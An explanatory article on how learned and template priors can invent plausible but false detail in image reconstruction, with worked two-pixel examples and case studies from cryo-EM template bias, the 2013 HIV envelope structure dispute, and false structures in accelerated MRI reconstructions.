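# Generative priors that invent evidence in scientific imaging and automated research

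## How a reconstruction fills in what was not measured

Image reconstruction computes a picture or a three-dimensional structure from indirect measurements. An MRI scanner records radio signals, an electron microscope records faint, noisy projections of a molecule, and software turns these records into images. The records are usually incomplete, so the software fills in the rest using assumptions about what the object is like. For decades researchers mostly wrote those assumptions by hand. Many newer methods instead learn them from collections of earlier images, and these methods can add detail that looks real and agrees with every measurement but is false. If a scientist then cites that detail as an observation, the method has in effect invented evidence. A similar gap between record and output exists when AI systems run experiments and write up the results as a paper or a verdict.

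### The inverse problem

Working out an object from indirect, incomplete or noisy measurements of it is an *inverse problem*. The usual way to write it is

y = F(x) + e

where x is the unknown object (for an image, a list of pixel values), y is the set of measurements and e is noise. F is the *forward model*, the rule that says what measurements a given object would produce. It describes the instrument, so researchers often know it well. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, a study of enlarging the tiny faces in surveillance footage, give a simple case: each pixel of the small picture is the average of a block of pixels in the large one, plus noise. In accelerated MRI, F is a Fourier transform followed by a mask that keeps only some of the coefficients.

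Recovering an object x from its measurements y is hard because the measurement process F discards information. When Baker and Kanade enlarged face images from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, they had to estimate 12,288 unknown numbers from 192 known ones. The *null space* of F is the set of changes to an object that leave its measurements the same. Here it includes any rearrangement of brightness within an 8 by 8 block of pixels that preserves the block's average.

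Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, split every object into two parts: a component that one can recover stably from the measurements, and a null component that is "invisible" to the instrument. They also assign to the null component anything that the instrument records so weakly that noise swamps it. That part of the picture has to come from a *prior*, meaning whatever the method assumes about the object before it sees the data. Bayes' rule combines the two:

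p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The term p(y | x) is the probability of the record if the object were x, and it depends on the forward model and the noise. The prior p(x) is the probability of the object before any measurement. Their product, after rescaling, is the posterior. A method may report the most probable x under the posterior or draw samples from it. If two objects differ only by something in the null space, p(y | x) is the same for both, so any preference between them comes from p(x) alone.

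### Two pixels

Suppose an object has two pixels and the instrument records only their sum, which is 10. Every pair of the form (5 + t, 5 − t) produces that record, so the null space consists of the changes (t, −t), which add t to one pixel and subtract it from the other.

Now suppose the training images all resemble (9, 1) and the true object is (5, 5). A method that learned its prior from those images returns (9, 1). The standard check is *data consistency*, which compares the actual measurements with those the reconstruction would have produced. The reconstruction matches the measurement exactly because its pixels also sum to 10, but both pixels are off by 4.

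Error bars may not reveal the error. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centered on (9, 1), with a standard deviation of 1 in each pixel, and the measured sum has no noise. The posterior for the first pixel is then 9 ± 0.7, so the true value of 5 lies more than five standard deviations away. A hundred samples from this posterior would cluster around (9, 1) and appear to confirm it. If the measured sum had been 12, the answer would have moved to (10, 2). The sum responds to the data, but the difference of 8 between the pixels comes from the training set. A measurement with a different null space, such as a reading of the first pixel alone, would expose the error.

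The error persists in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, for the same reason. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates the reconstruction into steps that follow the prior and steps that correct the image towards the measurements. In the two-pixel case, the prior step moves the estimate towards (9, 1). The correction step adds the same amount to both pixels until they sum to 10, so it never changes the difference between them. Jin and colleagues tested this account by altering the prior step and leaving the measurement correction as it was. On photographs of faces with a large square missing, human judges who could see the true image preferred the altered method in 91.1% of the cases where they had a preference. This is consistent with false content entering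 through the prior, although the percentage would be lower if ties were counted.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a network was trained to restore blurred and shrunken images of handwritten digits. The training set contained no 1s, 3s or 4s. Given a blurred 4, the network produced a clean 9, and when that 9 was blurred and shrunk in the same way, it matched the input to within the noise. The paper also proves that under certain conditions no method can avoid such errors.

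The missing 4s were only part of the cause. When Iagaru and colleagues trained the same network without noise, it restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including digits it had never seen. Without noise, no two digits in the collection have exactly the same blurred version, so the blurred image is enough to identify the original. With enough noise, the blurred versions of different digits become indistinguishable, and the prior determines which digit the network reconstructs.

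### Priors written by hand and priors learned from examples

The oldest priors are simple rules. A smoothness prior favours images in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, so for two pixels that sum to 10 it gives (5, 5). That happens to be right here, but the rule would give the same answer if the true values were (9, 1). A sparsity prior favours images with few non-zero elements. In its strictest form it gives (10, 0) or (0, 10), which it ranks equally.

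Rules of this sort tend to fail visibly. Baker and Kanade (2001), in *Super-Resolution*, showed that at high enough magnification any smoothness prior produces overly smooth pictures, no matter how many noiseless small images one combines. A viewer can at least tell that such a picture is missing detail.

The algorithm in *Hallucinating Faces* learns the missing detail from other faces. For each position in the enlarged face, it finds the training face that looks most similar there at low resolution and copies that face's fine brightness gradients. It then solves for an image that fits both the gradients and the original small image. The results were much better than standard interpolation on faces, but worse on a set of mostly outdoor scenes. Baker and Kanade used the word "hallucinated" approvingly for the added pixels. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health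 Data* recounts that *hallucination* remained a term of praise in image enhancement for years. But Baker and Kanade conceded that enlargement adds no new information, and remarked that a person asked to recognise the face would still be much more confident with the larger image.

A *generative prior* takes this further by using a model that learns from examples and can then produce realistic new ones, so its errors also look realistic. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) adds that generative models often capture local structure better than long-range structure, so an output can look right in every small region and be wrong as a whole.

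Bhadra and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual data. Their learned method was a U-Net, a neural network common in medical imaging, trained on 2,500 adult brain images. The two alternatives used no training images. One used a hand-made penalty that favours flat regions with few edges, and the other restricted the answer to images an untrained network can produce. The comparison below gives each method's median structural similarity to the true image (1 is a perfect match) within the regions where its prior had caused the most coherent errors.

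| Test images | U-Net | Hand-made penalty | Untrained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult brains, as in training | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children's brains, epilepsy surgery dataset | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net recovered fine structures in adult brains that the other two methods smoothed away. On the unfamiliar children's scans it no longer outperformed them, and its images contained distinct false structures that theirs did not. The study is small, with 69 test images of each type, and used a deliberately simplified scanner. But the three methods scored nearly the same on the children's scans, so an average quality score would do little to reveal that one of them was inserting structures.

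Researchers still use learned priors because fuller measurement takes time and money and sometimes exposes patients to radiation. An MRI scan is shorter if the scanner records fewer coefficients. In nuclear medicine, where the scanner detects a radioactive tracer inside the patient, *DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) lists lower doses, shorter scans and cheaper scanners among the potential benefits of cleaning up noisy images. For some objects, fuller measurement is impossible. No single dish is large enough to resolve a distant black hole, and the electron beam destroys a protein before it can yield a clear picture. Doing without a prior is not a real alternative either. The most neutral reconstruction that Bhadra and colleagues consider sets the null component to zero, which invents nothing but leaves its own artifacts.

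### What counts as a hallucination

A *hallucination* is content in an output that looks realistic but is false and is not supported by the measurement. A measurement supports one object over another only if it is more probable given the first, so an object can fit the measurement without being supported by it. For example, if an instrument measures only the sum of two pixels, a sum of 10 is equally probable given (9, 1) and (5, 5). If the true object were (9, 1), an output of (9, 1) would be correct and so not a hallucination, but the measurement would still provide no evidence that the pixels differ.

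Xia and colleagues found that definitions of hallucination in the literature are inconsistent and in places contradictory. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) compares three classification schemes. One sorts errors by cause, another by whether the output contradicts anatomy or the particular input, and the third by clinical severity. Iagaru and colleagues think the boundary depends on what a given application can accept. Some related failures are still worth distinguishing.

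Blur removes detail without adding any, and Jin and colleagues do not count it as hallucination, nor do they count missing texture or small pixel errors. Bhadra and colleagues do count oversmoothed structures, in maps that isolate the errors due to the prior, so hallucination rates from studies with different definitions are not comparable. Noise changes randomly from one recording to the next, but a hallucination can recur in every scan because the prior stays the same. Repeating the scan is therefore a weak test for hallucinations.

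Researchers disagree about whether omissions count as hallucinations. A network that has learned mostly from healthy patients may replace a real lesion with normal tissue. Xia and colleagues class this as general error and reserve "hallucination" for added abnormalities, while other authors they survey use the word for both. The same mechanism causes both errors. The two-pixel method, if trained on (5, 5), also removes the bright pixel from an object that is really (9, 1). The terminology matters little to a patient whose tumour was missed, but it matters for evidence because an added structure can be reported as a discovery, which is usually not possible for a missing one.

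Rathkopf defines a hallucination as a misrepresentation that the model's own generative activity produced and that nobody introduced on purpose. The requirement that it be unintended excludes the deliberate simplifications common in scientific models and, by the same reasoning, fabrication by a researcher. Errors copied from mislabelled training data are also excluded, because the model's generative activity didn't produce them.

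### Ideas to test and evidence

A hallucination does harm when someone uses it. In *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, an opinion article in the journal *Patterns*, Burger (2026) examines ten uses of generative AI in the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules, and asks what would happen in each case if the model hallucinated and nobody noticed.

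Researchers sometimes treat a model's output as an idea to test. For example, a model such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, can narrow a long list of candidate molecules to a few for the laboratory. If the model is wrong, researchers lose time and money or discard a candidate that would have worked, but the chosen candidates still have to pass a real experiment. Burger compares the damage to that of following a mistaken human hunch. In other uses, the output replaces measurements and goes directly into the analysis, so a false feature can become a false discovery without an experiment to check it. *Invented evidence* is a hallucination used as an observation to support a scientific claim.

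*From descriptive to generative*, a review of models that map gene activity across tissue, also says that gene-expression values a model has filled in need independent validation before anyone interprets them as biological discoveries.

Burger still allows some uses of synthetic data. For example, one proposal is to generate only the comparison data, the measurements one would expect if there were no effect. Hallucinations should then make the comparison group more varied, which would make a real effect harder to detect but would not create a false one. However, a model that stays too close to typical examples would produce comparison data less varied than reality, making ordinary differences look significant. Burger's argument assumes that the generated data are not obviously biased, and researchers would have to check this for each model.

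Reconstructed images are hard to divide this way because they mix measurement and guesswork in the same pixels. In the answer (9, 1), the sum was measured but the difference was invented, and nothing in the image shows which is which. Burger made a similar point to the science journalist Öz (2026) in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, saying that the usual danger is real data being corrupted somewhere in a complex computation, rather than a fabricated finding appearing alongside a true one.

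Rathkopf doubts that the line between proposing ideas and justifying them is so sharp, and gives a case where scientists reasonably rely on generated output before anyone has tested it. SEEDS is a diffusion model that takes a few conventional weather forecasts and generates hundreds more. Its developers cannot rule out that some of these forecasts are physically impossible. But forecasters use the whole set to estimate probabilities, such as the chance of rain, and the developers compared such probabilities with held-out data. Bad forecasts among the 512 do little harm as long as they are not too common and do not all err in the same way.

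The two-pixel method fails that last condition because all of its samples err in the same direction. Rathkopf's defence also requires mature knowledge of the thing under study, which scientists can use to build the filters and checks around the model. For the two pixels, someone would already need to know that objects like (5, 5) exist.

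## Cryo-electron microscopy: a template recovered from pure noise

A prior can be as simple as a single picture. Researchers use cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) to work out a protein's structure from images of frozen samples. They often select or align these images by comparing them with a reference that shows roughly what they expect to find. This can bias the result towards the reference, an effect called *template bias*. If the images are noisy enough, the procedure can reproduce the reference from data that contain no protein. In 2013, critics argued that this had happened with a published structure of an HIV protein.

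### From faint images to a structure

A microscopist freezes a thin film of protein solution and passes a beam of electrons through it. The electrons damage the protein, so the dose must be low. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Single-Particle Analysis* gives a typical total dose of 40 to 70 electrons per square ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). One image, called a micrograph, may contain hundreds of copies of the molecule, each a faint projection from an unknown direction.

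In the first computing step, *particle picking*, software scans the micrograph and cuts out small boxes that seem to contain a molecule, often by sliding a template across the picture and keeping the places that match it best. The software then aligns each box with a reference by estimating five numbers, two for the molecule's position and three for its orientation, and combines the aligned images into a three-dimensional map. If the alignment is right, averaging M images preserves the signal and reduces the random noise by a factor of √M, so 10,000 images reduce it a hundredfold. The software then uses the new map as the reference and repeats the alignment and reconstruction until the map stops improving.

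The error arises during alignment, where the software is free to choose five numbers for every image. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, explain that at fine detail the images contain far more noise than signal, so the software partly fits each image's noise to features in the current map. Those features become slightly stronger in the next map, and the software fits more noise to them in the next cycle, until they become fixed. This differs from inventing content in the null space of the forward model, where the instrument records nothing.

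### Einstein from noise

Microscopists have long taught this by aligning images of pure noise to a template and averaging them. Chen and colleagues recall an early simulation in which the average of 128 noise images aligned to a picture of six discs strikingly resembled the discs. The better-known version uses a photograph of Albert Einstein. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the structural biologist Helen Saibil, reprints a result by Shatsky and colleagues in which his face appears in the average of 1,000 images of white noise.

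Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026), in *Einstein from Noise*, analyse the procedure mathematically. They use a one-dimensional signal with d pixels, where the only unknown is a cyclic shift: pixels pushed off one end return at the other. Let x be the template, let n₁, …, n_M be images of pure noise, and let T_ℓ stand for a shift by ℓ pixels. For each noise image the software finds the shift at which the template matches it best:

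R_i = the ℓ that maximises ⟨n_i, T_ℓ x⟩

The angle brackets multiply two images pixel by pixel and add up the products. The software then undoes each shift and averages:

x̂ = (1/M) Σ T_(−R_i) n_i

Without the shifts, the average would tend to zero as M grows. With them, the match between x̂ and the template equals the average of the best matches in the individual images. The best of several chance matches tends to be positive, so x̂ resembles the template. Balanov and colleagues prove that this correlation is positive without assuming Gaussian noise.

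Two pixels are enough to see it. Take the template (1, 0), and let each noise image be a pair of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The only possible shifts are to leave the pair alone or to swap it. The better match is whichever puts the larger number first, so (−0.8, 0.4) becomes (0.4, −0.8). The larger of two such numbers averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, and the smaller averages −0.56σ. The result is therefore close to

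(0.56σ, −0.56σ)

This is the template with its overall brightness removed and its contrast rescaled. If the software had used the template (0, 1) on the same noise, the bright pixel would have appeared on the other side.

For larger images, the likeness is easiest to explain with a Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Edges appear where the crests of many waves line up, so the phases largely determine where the contours of a face lie. An image with the right phases and the wrong magnitudes has odd contrast but is still recognisable.

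In pure noise the phases are random. Shifting an image moves all its waves together, and the best-matching shift is one where their crests happen to lie near those of the template's waves, especially the strong ones. The remaining phase errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they cancel in the average. Balanov and colleagues prove that the phases of x̂ converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error that falls as 1/M. Using a hundred times as many noise images therefore cuts the typical phase error to a tenth, so collecting more data makes the false face clearer. In a small image the magnitudes need not converge to the template's, but as the number of pixels grows without limit, the average approaches a scaled copy of the template.

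### Comparing two halves of the data

The usual way to judge a cryo-EM map is the *half-map test*, which compares two reconstructions made separately from two halves of the data. The Fourier shell correlation (FSC) measures how well they match at each level of detail, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no correlation. Random noise differs between the halves, so agreement should come only from the molecule.

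The reported resolution is usually the level of detail at which the FSC falls to 0.143. That sounds lenient, but each half-map has only half the images and so twice the noise power of the full map. If the noise in the halves is independent, the correlation between the full map and a perfect one is

C = √(2·FSC / (1 + FSC))

which is 0.5 when the FSC is 0.143.

The calculation fails if both halves are aligned to the same reference. Suppose a researcher splits 2,000 pairs of pure noise into two sets of 1,000 and aligns both sets to (1, 0). Both averages come out near (0.56σ, −0.56σ), with a standard error of about 0.03σ in each pixel. The averages agree closely, but both are wrong because the true object is (0, 0). Comparing the halves can detect random error, but not an error they share.

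The remedy is to give each half its own reference and process the halves separately until the end. In an image with thousands of pixels, two unrelated references have almost no chance of agreeing in fine detail, although with only two pixels they would favour the same one half of the time. Chen and colleagues credit Nikolaus Grigorieff as the first to conclude that a reliable FSC needs independent references. A validation task force later called this approach the "gold-standard" FSC.

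By 2013 the remedy of refining two halves of the data separately had been known for at least 12 years, yet Chen and colleagues wrote that many laboratories still refined all their images against one reference and split them only at the end. One reason they gave was that half the data produces a poorer reference, which might worsen alignment. Another was that overfitted noise makes a map look sharper and so impresses colleagues, referees and funders. Scheres and Chen had already found that keeping the halves separate did not lower the resolution.

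### The HIV envelope trimer

HIV enters cells using a spike called the envelope trimer. The spike is the virus's only target for neutralising antibodies, so vaccine designers want to know its shape. In 2013 a Harvard team led by Youdong Mao and Joseph Sodroski published a structure of it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with a stated resolution of about 6 Å. Richard Henderson, a pioneer of cryo-electron microscopy and a co-author of the noise-substitution paper, later published a critical article in the same journal with "Einstein from noise" in its title. The journal also printed letters by Marin van Heel, titled *Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise*, and by Subramaniam (2013), titled *Structure of trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins*, as well as a reply from Mao's team. Balanov and colleagues describe the central question as whether the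 images contained informative data or only noise.

Mao's team had reported a gold-standard test, but Steven Ludtke of Baylor College of Medicine objected in a mailing-list exchange that August that they had used the same reference for both supposedly independent refinements (preserved in a message from Costa, 2013). The same thing happens with the two pixels aligned to (1, 0).

One possible answer was that the reference reportedly had a resolution of 11 Å, while the final map reached 6 Å. If the team had strictly filtered the reference to 11 Å, the halves could not have copied finer detail from it. Ludtke suspected that the filtering had not been rigorous. Pawel Penczek, another specialist, replied that he knew of no stated rule for the resolution of a reference in a gold-standard procedure. He worried more about the confidence that labels like "gold-standard" give, since a researcher who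 has followed a well-known preventive method may think the structure is beyond doubt.

Ludtke thought only public raw data could settle the matter. But the team's entry in EMPIAR, a public archive of raw microscope images, has a release date two days before Ludtke's message (*HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer micrographs*, 2013).

The fullest technical defence came from Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski (2013), in *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs*. They simulated 200 micrographs of pure noise, searched them with a projection of the HIV trimer and kept the 20 to 25 best-matching boxes from each, 4,485 in all. When they averaged these boxes without further alignment, the result closely resembled the HIV template, and they did not dispute that noise can produce a trimer.

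They argued that a different kind of alignment removes it. For each image, *maximum-likelihood* alignment weights every possible position by its probability instead of choosing the single best one. If an image is only noise, many positions are about equally probable, and the false structure averages out. Mao and colleagues ran this method for more than 3,000 rounds from three starting pictures: a noise image, a featureless blurred disc, and the false trimer. The trimer faded away in the last case and never appeared in the other two. They repeated the test with 4,591 boxes from real micrographs of ice without protein and got the same result. A later journal version, *Robustness of signal detection in cryo-electron microscopy via a bi-objective-function approach*, includes the same pure-noise test.

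The two-pixel case suggests why this can work. When likelihood weighting starts from the false average (0.56σ, −0.56σ) and is applied to unselected noise pairs with a known noise level, the first round reduces the average to about (0.39σ, −0.39σ) and the second to about (0.31σ, −0.31σ). Further rounds bring it towards zero.

Mao and colleagues also tested data that contained real signal. They simulated micrographs that each contained 323 copies of an influenza protein, added noise, and picked particles with the HIV template. The likelihood method recovered the influenza protein at signal-to-noise ratios of 0.002 and above, and the HIV trimer did not appear at any noise level. This is good evidence that the picking template need not dictate the outcome, although the simulated particles were all identical and free of the contamination found in real ice. But the tests covered only two-dimensional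 averages, so they don't address Ludtke's objection to the three-dimensional refinement, in which both halves of the data had the same reference.

In late October 2013, new structures made Mao's model look wrong. One paper from the National Cancer Institute and two from a collaboration between Scripps and Weill Cornell described similar shapes for the trimer. Grant reported in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* that the new structures had three helices where Mao's model had a central cavity, and that some scientists wanted Mao's paper retracted. One of the Scripps papers used X-ray crystallography, which does not rely on aligning noisy pictures of single molecules.

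The comparison was imperfect. Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) noted that the protein is small and unstable and that researchers introduce mutations to stabilise it, so different groups were not imaging exactly the same molecule. Nor would a wrong structure prove template bias. But the shared reference had removed the test best able to rule out template bias, which left little reason to trust the 6 Å figure.

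### Measuring overfitting and sharing the half-maps

Chen and colleagues wanted a test that would work with any software, including programs that do not keep the halves apart. In *noise substitution*, a researcher copies the particle images and destroys the information in the copy beyond a chosen level of detail. The simplest way is to randomise the Fourier phases there, which leaves the strength of each wave unchanged but means the waves no longer encode a structure. The researcher then processes the original and altered images in the same way.

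Any agreement between the halves of the altered copy, beyond the chosen level, must come from the processing. If FSC_t is the correlation for the original data and FSC_n the correlation for the altered data, the corrected value is

FSC_true = (FSC_t − FSC_n) / (1 − FSC_n)

For example, if the original halves have a correlation of 0.40 at some level of detail and the altered halves have 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.20. The formula assumes that both copies are overfitted by about the same amount.

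Chen and colleagues tried this on 43,758 images of the enzyme beta-galactosidase. They found no overfitting when each half of the data had its own reference. When both halves shared a single reference, the apparent resolution was 6.3 Å, which the correction changed to 7.0 Å. The loss was modest, but the images were good, the protein's structure was already known, and the refinement began from a reliable model.

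Neither noise substitution nor the FSC can show that the starting model was right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for noise substitution, their own method, and recommend other checks of the model, such as *tilt pairs*. The microscopist photographs the same particles twice, tilting the sample by a known angle in between. If the map and the alignments are correct, the orientations computed from the two photographs should differ by that angle. Noise aligned to a template would not be expected to pass this test, because the tilt angle comes from the microscope stage and not from the reference.

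Since February 2022 the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, the public archive of cryo-EM maps, has required researchers who deposit a single-particle structure to include its two half-maps. Anyone can then recompute the FSC and see whether a mask or a filter has inflated it. In a dispute over liquid-phase electron microscopy, which images molecules in liquid instead of ice, critics could not repeat the comparison because the half-maps were missing. But two half-maps that agree because of a common template look much like two that agree because of a real molecule. To tell them apart, a critic needs the raw images or at least a full account of the processing.

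### Bias from picking the particles

Separate references protect the alignment, but particle picking happens before it. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026) study what happens when software selects noise because it looks like a template. They distinguish this from the "Einstein from noise" effect, where the software keeps every image and the bias comes from aligning the images to the template.

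In the two-pixel case, suppose the picker uses the template (1, 0) and keeps a pair only if its first pixel exceeds σ. About one noise pair in six passes. The kept pairs average (1.53σ, 0), an exact multiple of the template, although nobody has aligned anything. If a researcher then splits the kept pairs into two halves, both halves contain the same bias before any reference is used for alignment, and keeping them separate afterwards does not remove it.

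Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory searched 1,000 micrographs of simulated noise using 20 projections of a known structure as templates, once with a ribosome from the malaria parasite and once with beta-galactosidase. Each search yielded 200,000 image patches. RELION, a standard cryo-EM program, then sorted these into 20 classes without a starting reference, and the class averages closely resembled the templates. In a three-dimensional version, they extracted 20,000 small volumes from pure noise, and the structure refined from them had a correlation of 0.9 with the template.

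This seems to contradict Mao and colleagues, whose false trimer faded under a similar analysis. The two-pixel case partly explains the discrepancy. Likelihood weighting removes the bias from unselected noise because that noise contains no pattern. But in the pairs that passed the picker, the average squared difference between the pixels is about 3.5σ², instead of the 2σ² expected from unselected noise. Selection has put a real pattern into the data, and likelihood weighting will preserve it.

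Whether that pattern survives in practice seems to depend on the set-up. Mao and colleagues used one template and 4,485 boxes, and let the software shift and rotate each box freely, which helps blur a weak pattern. The new experiment had 20 templates and about 45 times as many boxes, and RELION did not rotate the boxes in the ribosome and beta-galactosidase examples. However, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory report similar behaviour across several algorithms and configurations. The earlier result therefore shows that likelihood alignment can remove picking bias, but not that it generally will. Modern datasets also tend to be large.

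Many laboratories now pick particles with neural networks trained on labelled examples. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory tested Topaz, a widely used one, and found that it too introduced reproducible structure when run on pure noise and on very noisy micrographs. A trained network has no template for a user to inspect, so the form of its bias is harder to predict.

A simple precaution when picking particles with a template is to start with a shape that has no detail. In the influenza simulations, Mao and colleagues found that a blurred disc located all 323 particles in a micrograph without false picks at signal-to-noise ratios down to 0.005. At a ratio of 0.0005, about 7% of its picks were false. The disc also centred the particles better than a projection of the influenza protein did. It cannot introduce the helices of a protein, although it can still select noise that looks like a disc.

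The user cannot swap the template for a disc when the picker is a neural network, but a blank sample, such as the protein-free ice that Mao's team photographed, would still work as a control. The researcher would run the same picker and later steps on it, with about as many boxes as in the real experiment, and see whether a protein appears.

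## MRI: false vessels in accelerated brain scans

In accelerated MRI, the scanner skips some of the data to save time. A trained network fills in the missing part using what it learned from earlier scans, and the result can include anatomy the patient does not have. A public competition in 2020 produced several examples in brain images that scored well on the usual measure of quality. Hospitals have since begun to use commercial versions of the technique.

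### How a network replaces skipped data

An MRI scanner records Fourier coefficients rather than pixels. These give the strength and phase of each wave that makes up the image. The scanner collects them line by line in a grid called *k-space*. Coefficients near the centre describe broad areas of light and dark, while those further out describe edges and fine detail. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, explain that hardware limits how fast a scanner can collect lines, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer of them, which is called *undersampling*. A scan with fourfold acceleration collects a quarter of the lines.

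For an image of two pixels, k-space holds two numbers, the sum of the pixels and their difference. An instrument that records only a sum of 10 is therefore an MRI scanner running at twofold acceleration and skipping the difference. Similarly, if a scanner skips every second line of k-space for a full-sized image, the data give only the sum of each pair of pixels half a picture apart, and a simple reconstruction shows the head overlaid with a shifted copy of itself.

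Scanners recover some of the missing information with several receiver coils, each of which picks up nearby tissue more strongly. Suppose one coil records a + 0.5b and another records 0.5a + b. If the readings are 9.5 and 5.5, the only solution is a = 9 and b = 1, and no prior is needed. But if the coils are nearly alike and record a + 0.9b and 0.9a + b, their readings differ by only a tenth of a − b. An error of 0.1 in one reading then shifts the estimate of a − b by 1. At higher accelerations, more pixels overlap, the coils separate them less reliably, and the reconstruction depends more on the prior.

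Researchers train a network for this by deleting some of the lines from complete scans and adjusting the network until its output resembles the complete image. The leading designs, like the diffusion method of Jin and colleagues, alternate between steps that follow the learned prior and steps that correct the image towards the recorded data. One finalist in the 2020 competition ran 10 such rounds and another ran 25. The network can only fill in the skipped lines with what usually accompanied similar recorded data in the training set.

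### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

The organisers, from Facebook AI Research and New York University, gave competitors thousands of complete brain scans for training. For the contest they used 894 more scans, released only in undersampled form. Eight groups made 19 submissions in three tracks. Two tracks used scans from Siemens scanners like those in the training data, one at fourfold acceleration and the other at eightfold. The third, a "transfer" track, used fourfold acceleration on GE and Philips scanners, which were not represented in the training data.

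Three finalists in each track were chosen by an automatic score. For six cases per track, six radiologists then compared the finalists' images with the complete scans and ranked the images by how well they showed the disease. At fourfold acceleration, several radiologists saw little difference between the finalists in this respect. At eightfold acceleration and in the transfer track, several said that none of the images would be acceptable.

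The radiologists also noticed structures that were not in the complete scans, and Muckley and colleagues published an example from each track. An image at fourfold acceleration contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the magnetic field nearby. One at eightfold acceleration had a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and the edges of a mass next to the brain were blurred. In the transfer track, a network added what looked like a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a prominent vessel.

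Other networks made the opposite error, turning an abnormality into a normal-looking structure such as a sulcus or a vessel. In at least one case, an early layer of the network seems to have created an artifact that later layers turned into a normal-looking structure. A radiologist may recognise a streak as an artifact and ignore it, but has no reason to question a vessel that looks normal.

We can't tell from the competition how common these errors were, because the radiologists saw 18 cases and Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic way to count hallucinations in the rest. The networks are also six years old now. But they were the best entries in an open contest, and the recorded data constrained them at every round.

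### Why the similarity scores stayed high

The automatic score was the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares an image with a reference in small windows. For each position of the window it calculates

SSIM = [(2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2s₁₂ + c₂)] / [(m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(s₁² + s₂² + c₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the two images in the window, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and s₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when the two images get brighter and darker in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical windows score 1. The score for the image is the average over all windows.

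Because of that averaging, a false vessel can have little effect on the score. Suppose the vessel is 3 pixels wide and 20 long, the image measures 320 by 320 pixels, and the windows are 7 pixels square. Of the 98,596 possible windows, 234 touch the vessel. Even if the SSIM in every one of them fell from 0.96 to 0, the image's score would drop by only 0.0023. The top three teams in the fourfold track averaged 0.964, 0.960 and 0.959, so that drop is a little over half the gap between first and second place. The score for a whole scan also averages over its slices, which makes the drop even smaller.

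Errors with no medical importance can lower the score far more than a false vessel does. One team set the air around the head to almost zero, where the reference images contained faint noise. Because a flat patch does not correlate with noise, the team's score fell by about 0.3, more than a hundred times the largest possible penalty for the vessel.

The finalists had also trained their networks to maximise SSIM or a measure that included a close variant of it, which partly explains their high scores. SSIM was still informative about overall quality, since the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the radiologists' best ranking in 16 of the 18 cases. But a high average score is not evidence that any particular structure in the image is real.

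SSIM does respond to hallucinations locally. In simulated scans of children's brains, Bhadra and colleagues found that SSIM was typically lower in regions with coherent errors from the prior than in the rest of the image. To use this difference, however, a researcher needs the complete scan and a way to find those regions.

### Mapping the errors that come from the prior

An ordinary error map, which is the reconstruction minus the true image, mixes the effects of noise, the prior and mistakes in the forward model. Bhadra and colleagues separate the error into a part that can be checked against the measurements and a part in the null space, and call the results *hallucination maps*. With a single coil, this only requires taking the Fourier transform of the error, separating the recorded lines from the skipped ones, and turning each set back into an image.

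For example, suppose the true pixels are (5, 5) and a reconstruction gives (10, 2). The error is

(5, −3) = (1, 1) + (4, −4)

The first part is an error in the sum, and the second is an error in the difference. The scanner recorded only the sum, so a data-consistency step would remove the first part and leave (9, 1).

Researchers can draw the map for the measured part without the true image, by comparing the reconstruction with a stable estimate computed from the data alone. The null-space map requires the true image, so researchers can draw it in simulations and in studies with complete reference scans, but not for a patient who has had only the fast scan.

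Bhadra and colleagues added random phase errors to their simulated test data to imitate an imperfect model of the scanner. In one example, all three reconstruction methods produced the same false structure. It appeared in the ordinary error maps but not in the maps of significant null-space errors, which suggests that the prior was not the cause. A better model of the scanner might remove that structure, but it would not correct an error in the skipped lines.

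To pick out errors that might mislead a radiologist, they smoothed each null-space map, kept the strongest 5% of values and discarded patches smaller than 100 pixels. They offer this only as a simple example. A suitable filter depends on the diagnosis, and one designed for tumours might discard a thin vessel.

### Accuracy on one image can cause errors on another

A hallucination map can show where a prior went wrong but not whether a better network could have avoided the error. An earlier theorem by Nina Gottschling and colleagues, which Iagaru and colleagues restate and extend, shows that sometimes a better network could not have avoided it. Let x be a patient's true image, d a detail that the patient does not have, such as a vessel, and f the forward model without noise. Suppose that f(x + d) and f(x) differ by less than the noise. A noisy record of x could then also be a record of x +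 d. A method that accurately reconstructs x + d from the noisy records x + d could produce will therefore also return something close to x + d for this patient, including the vessel the patient does not have.

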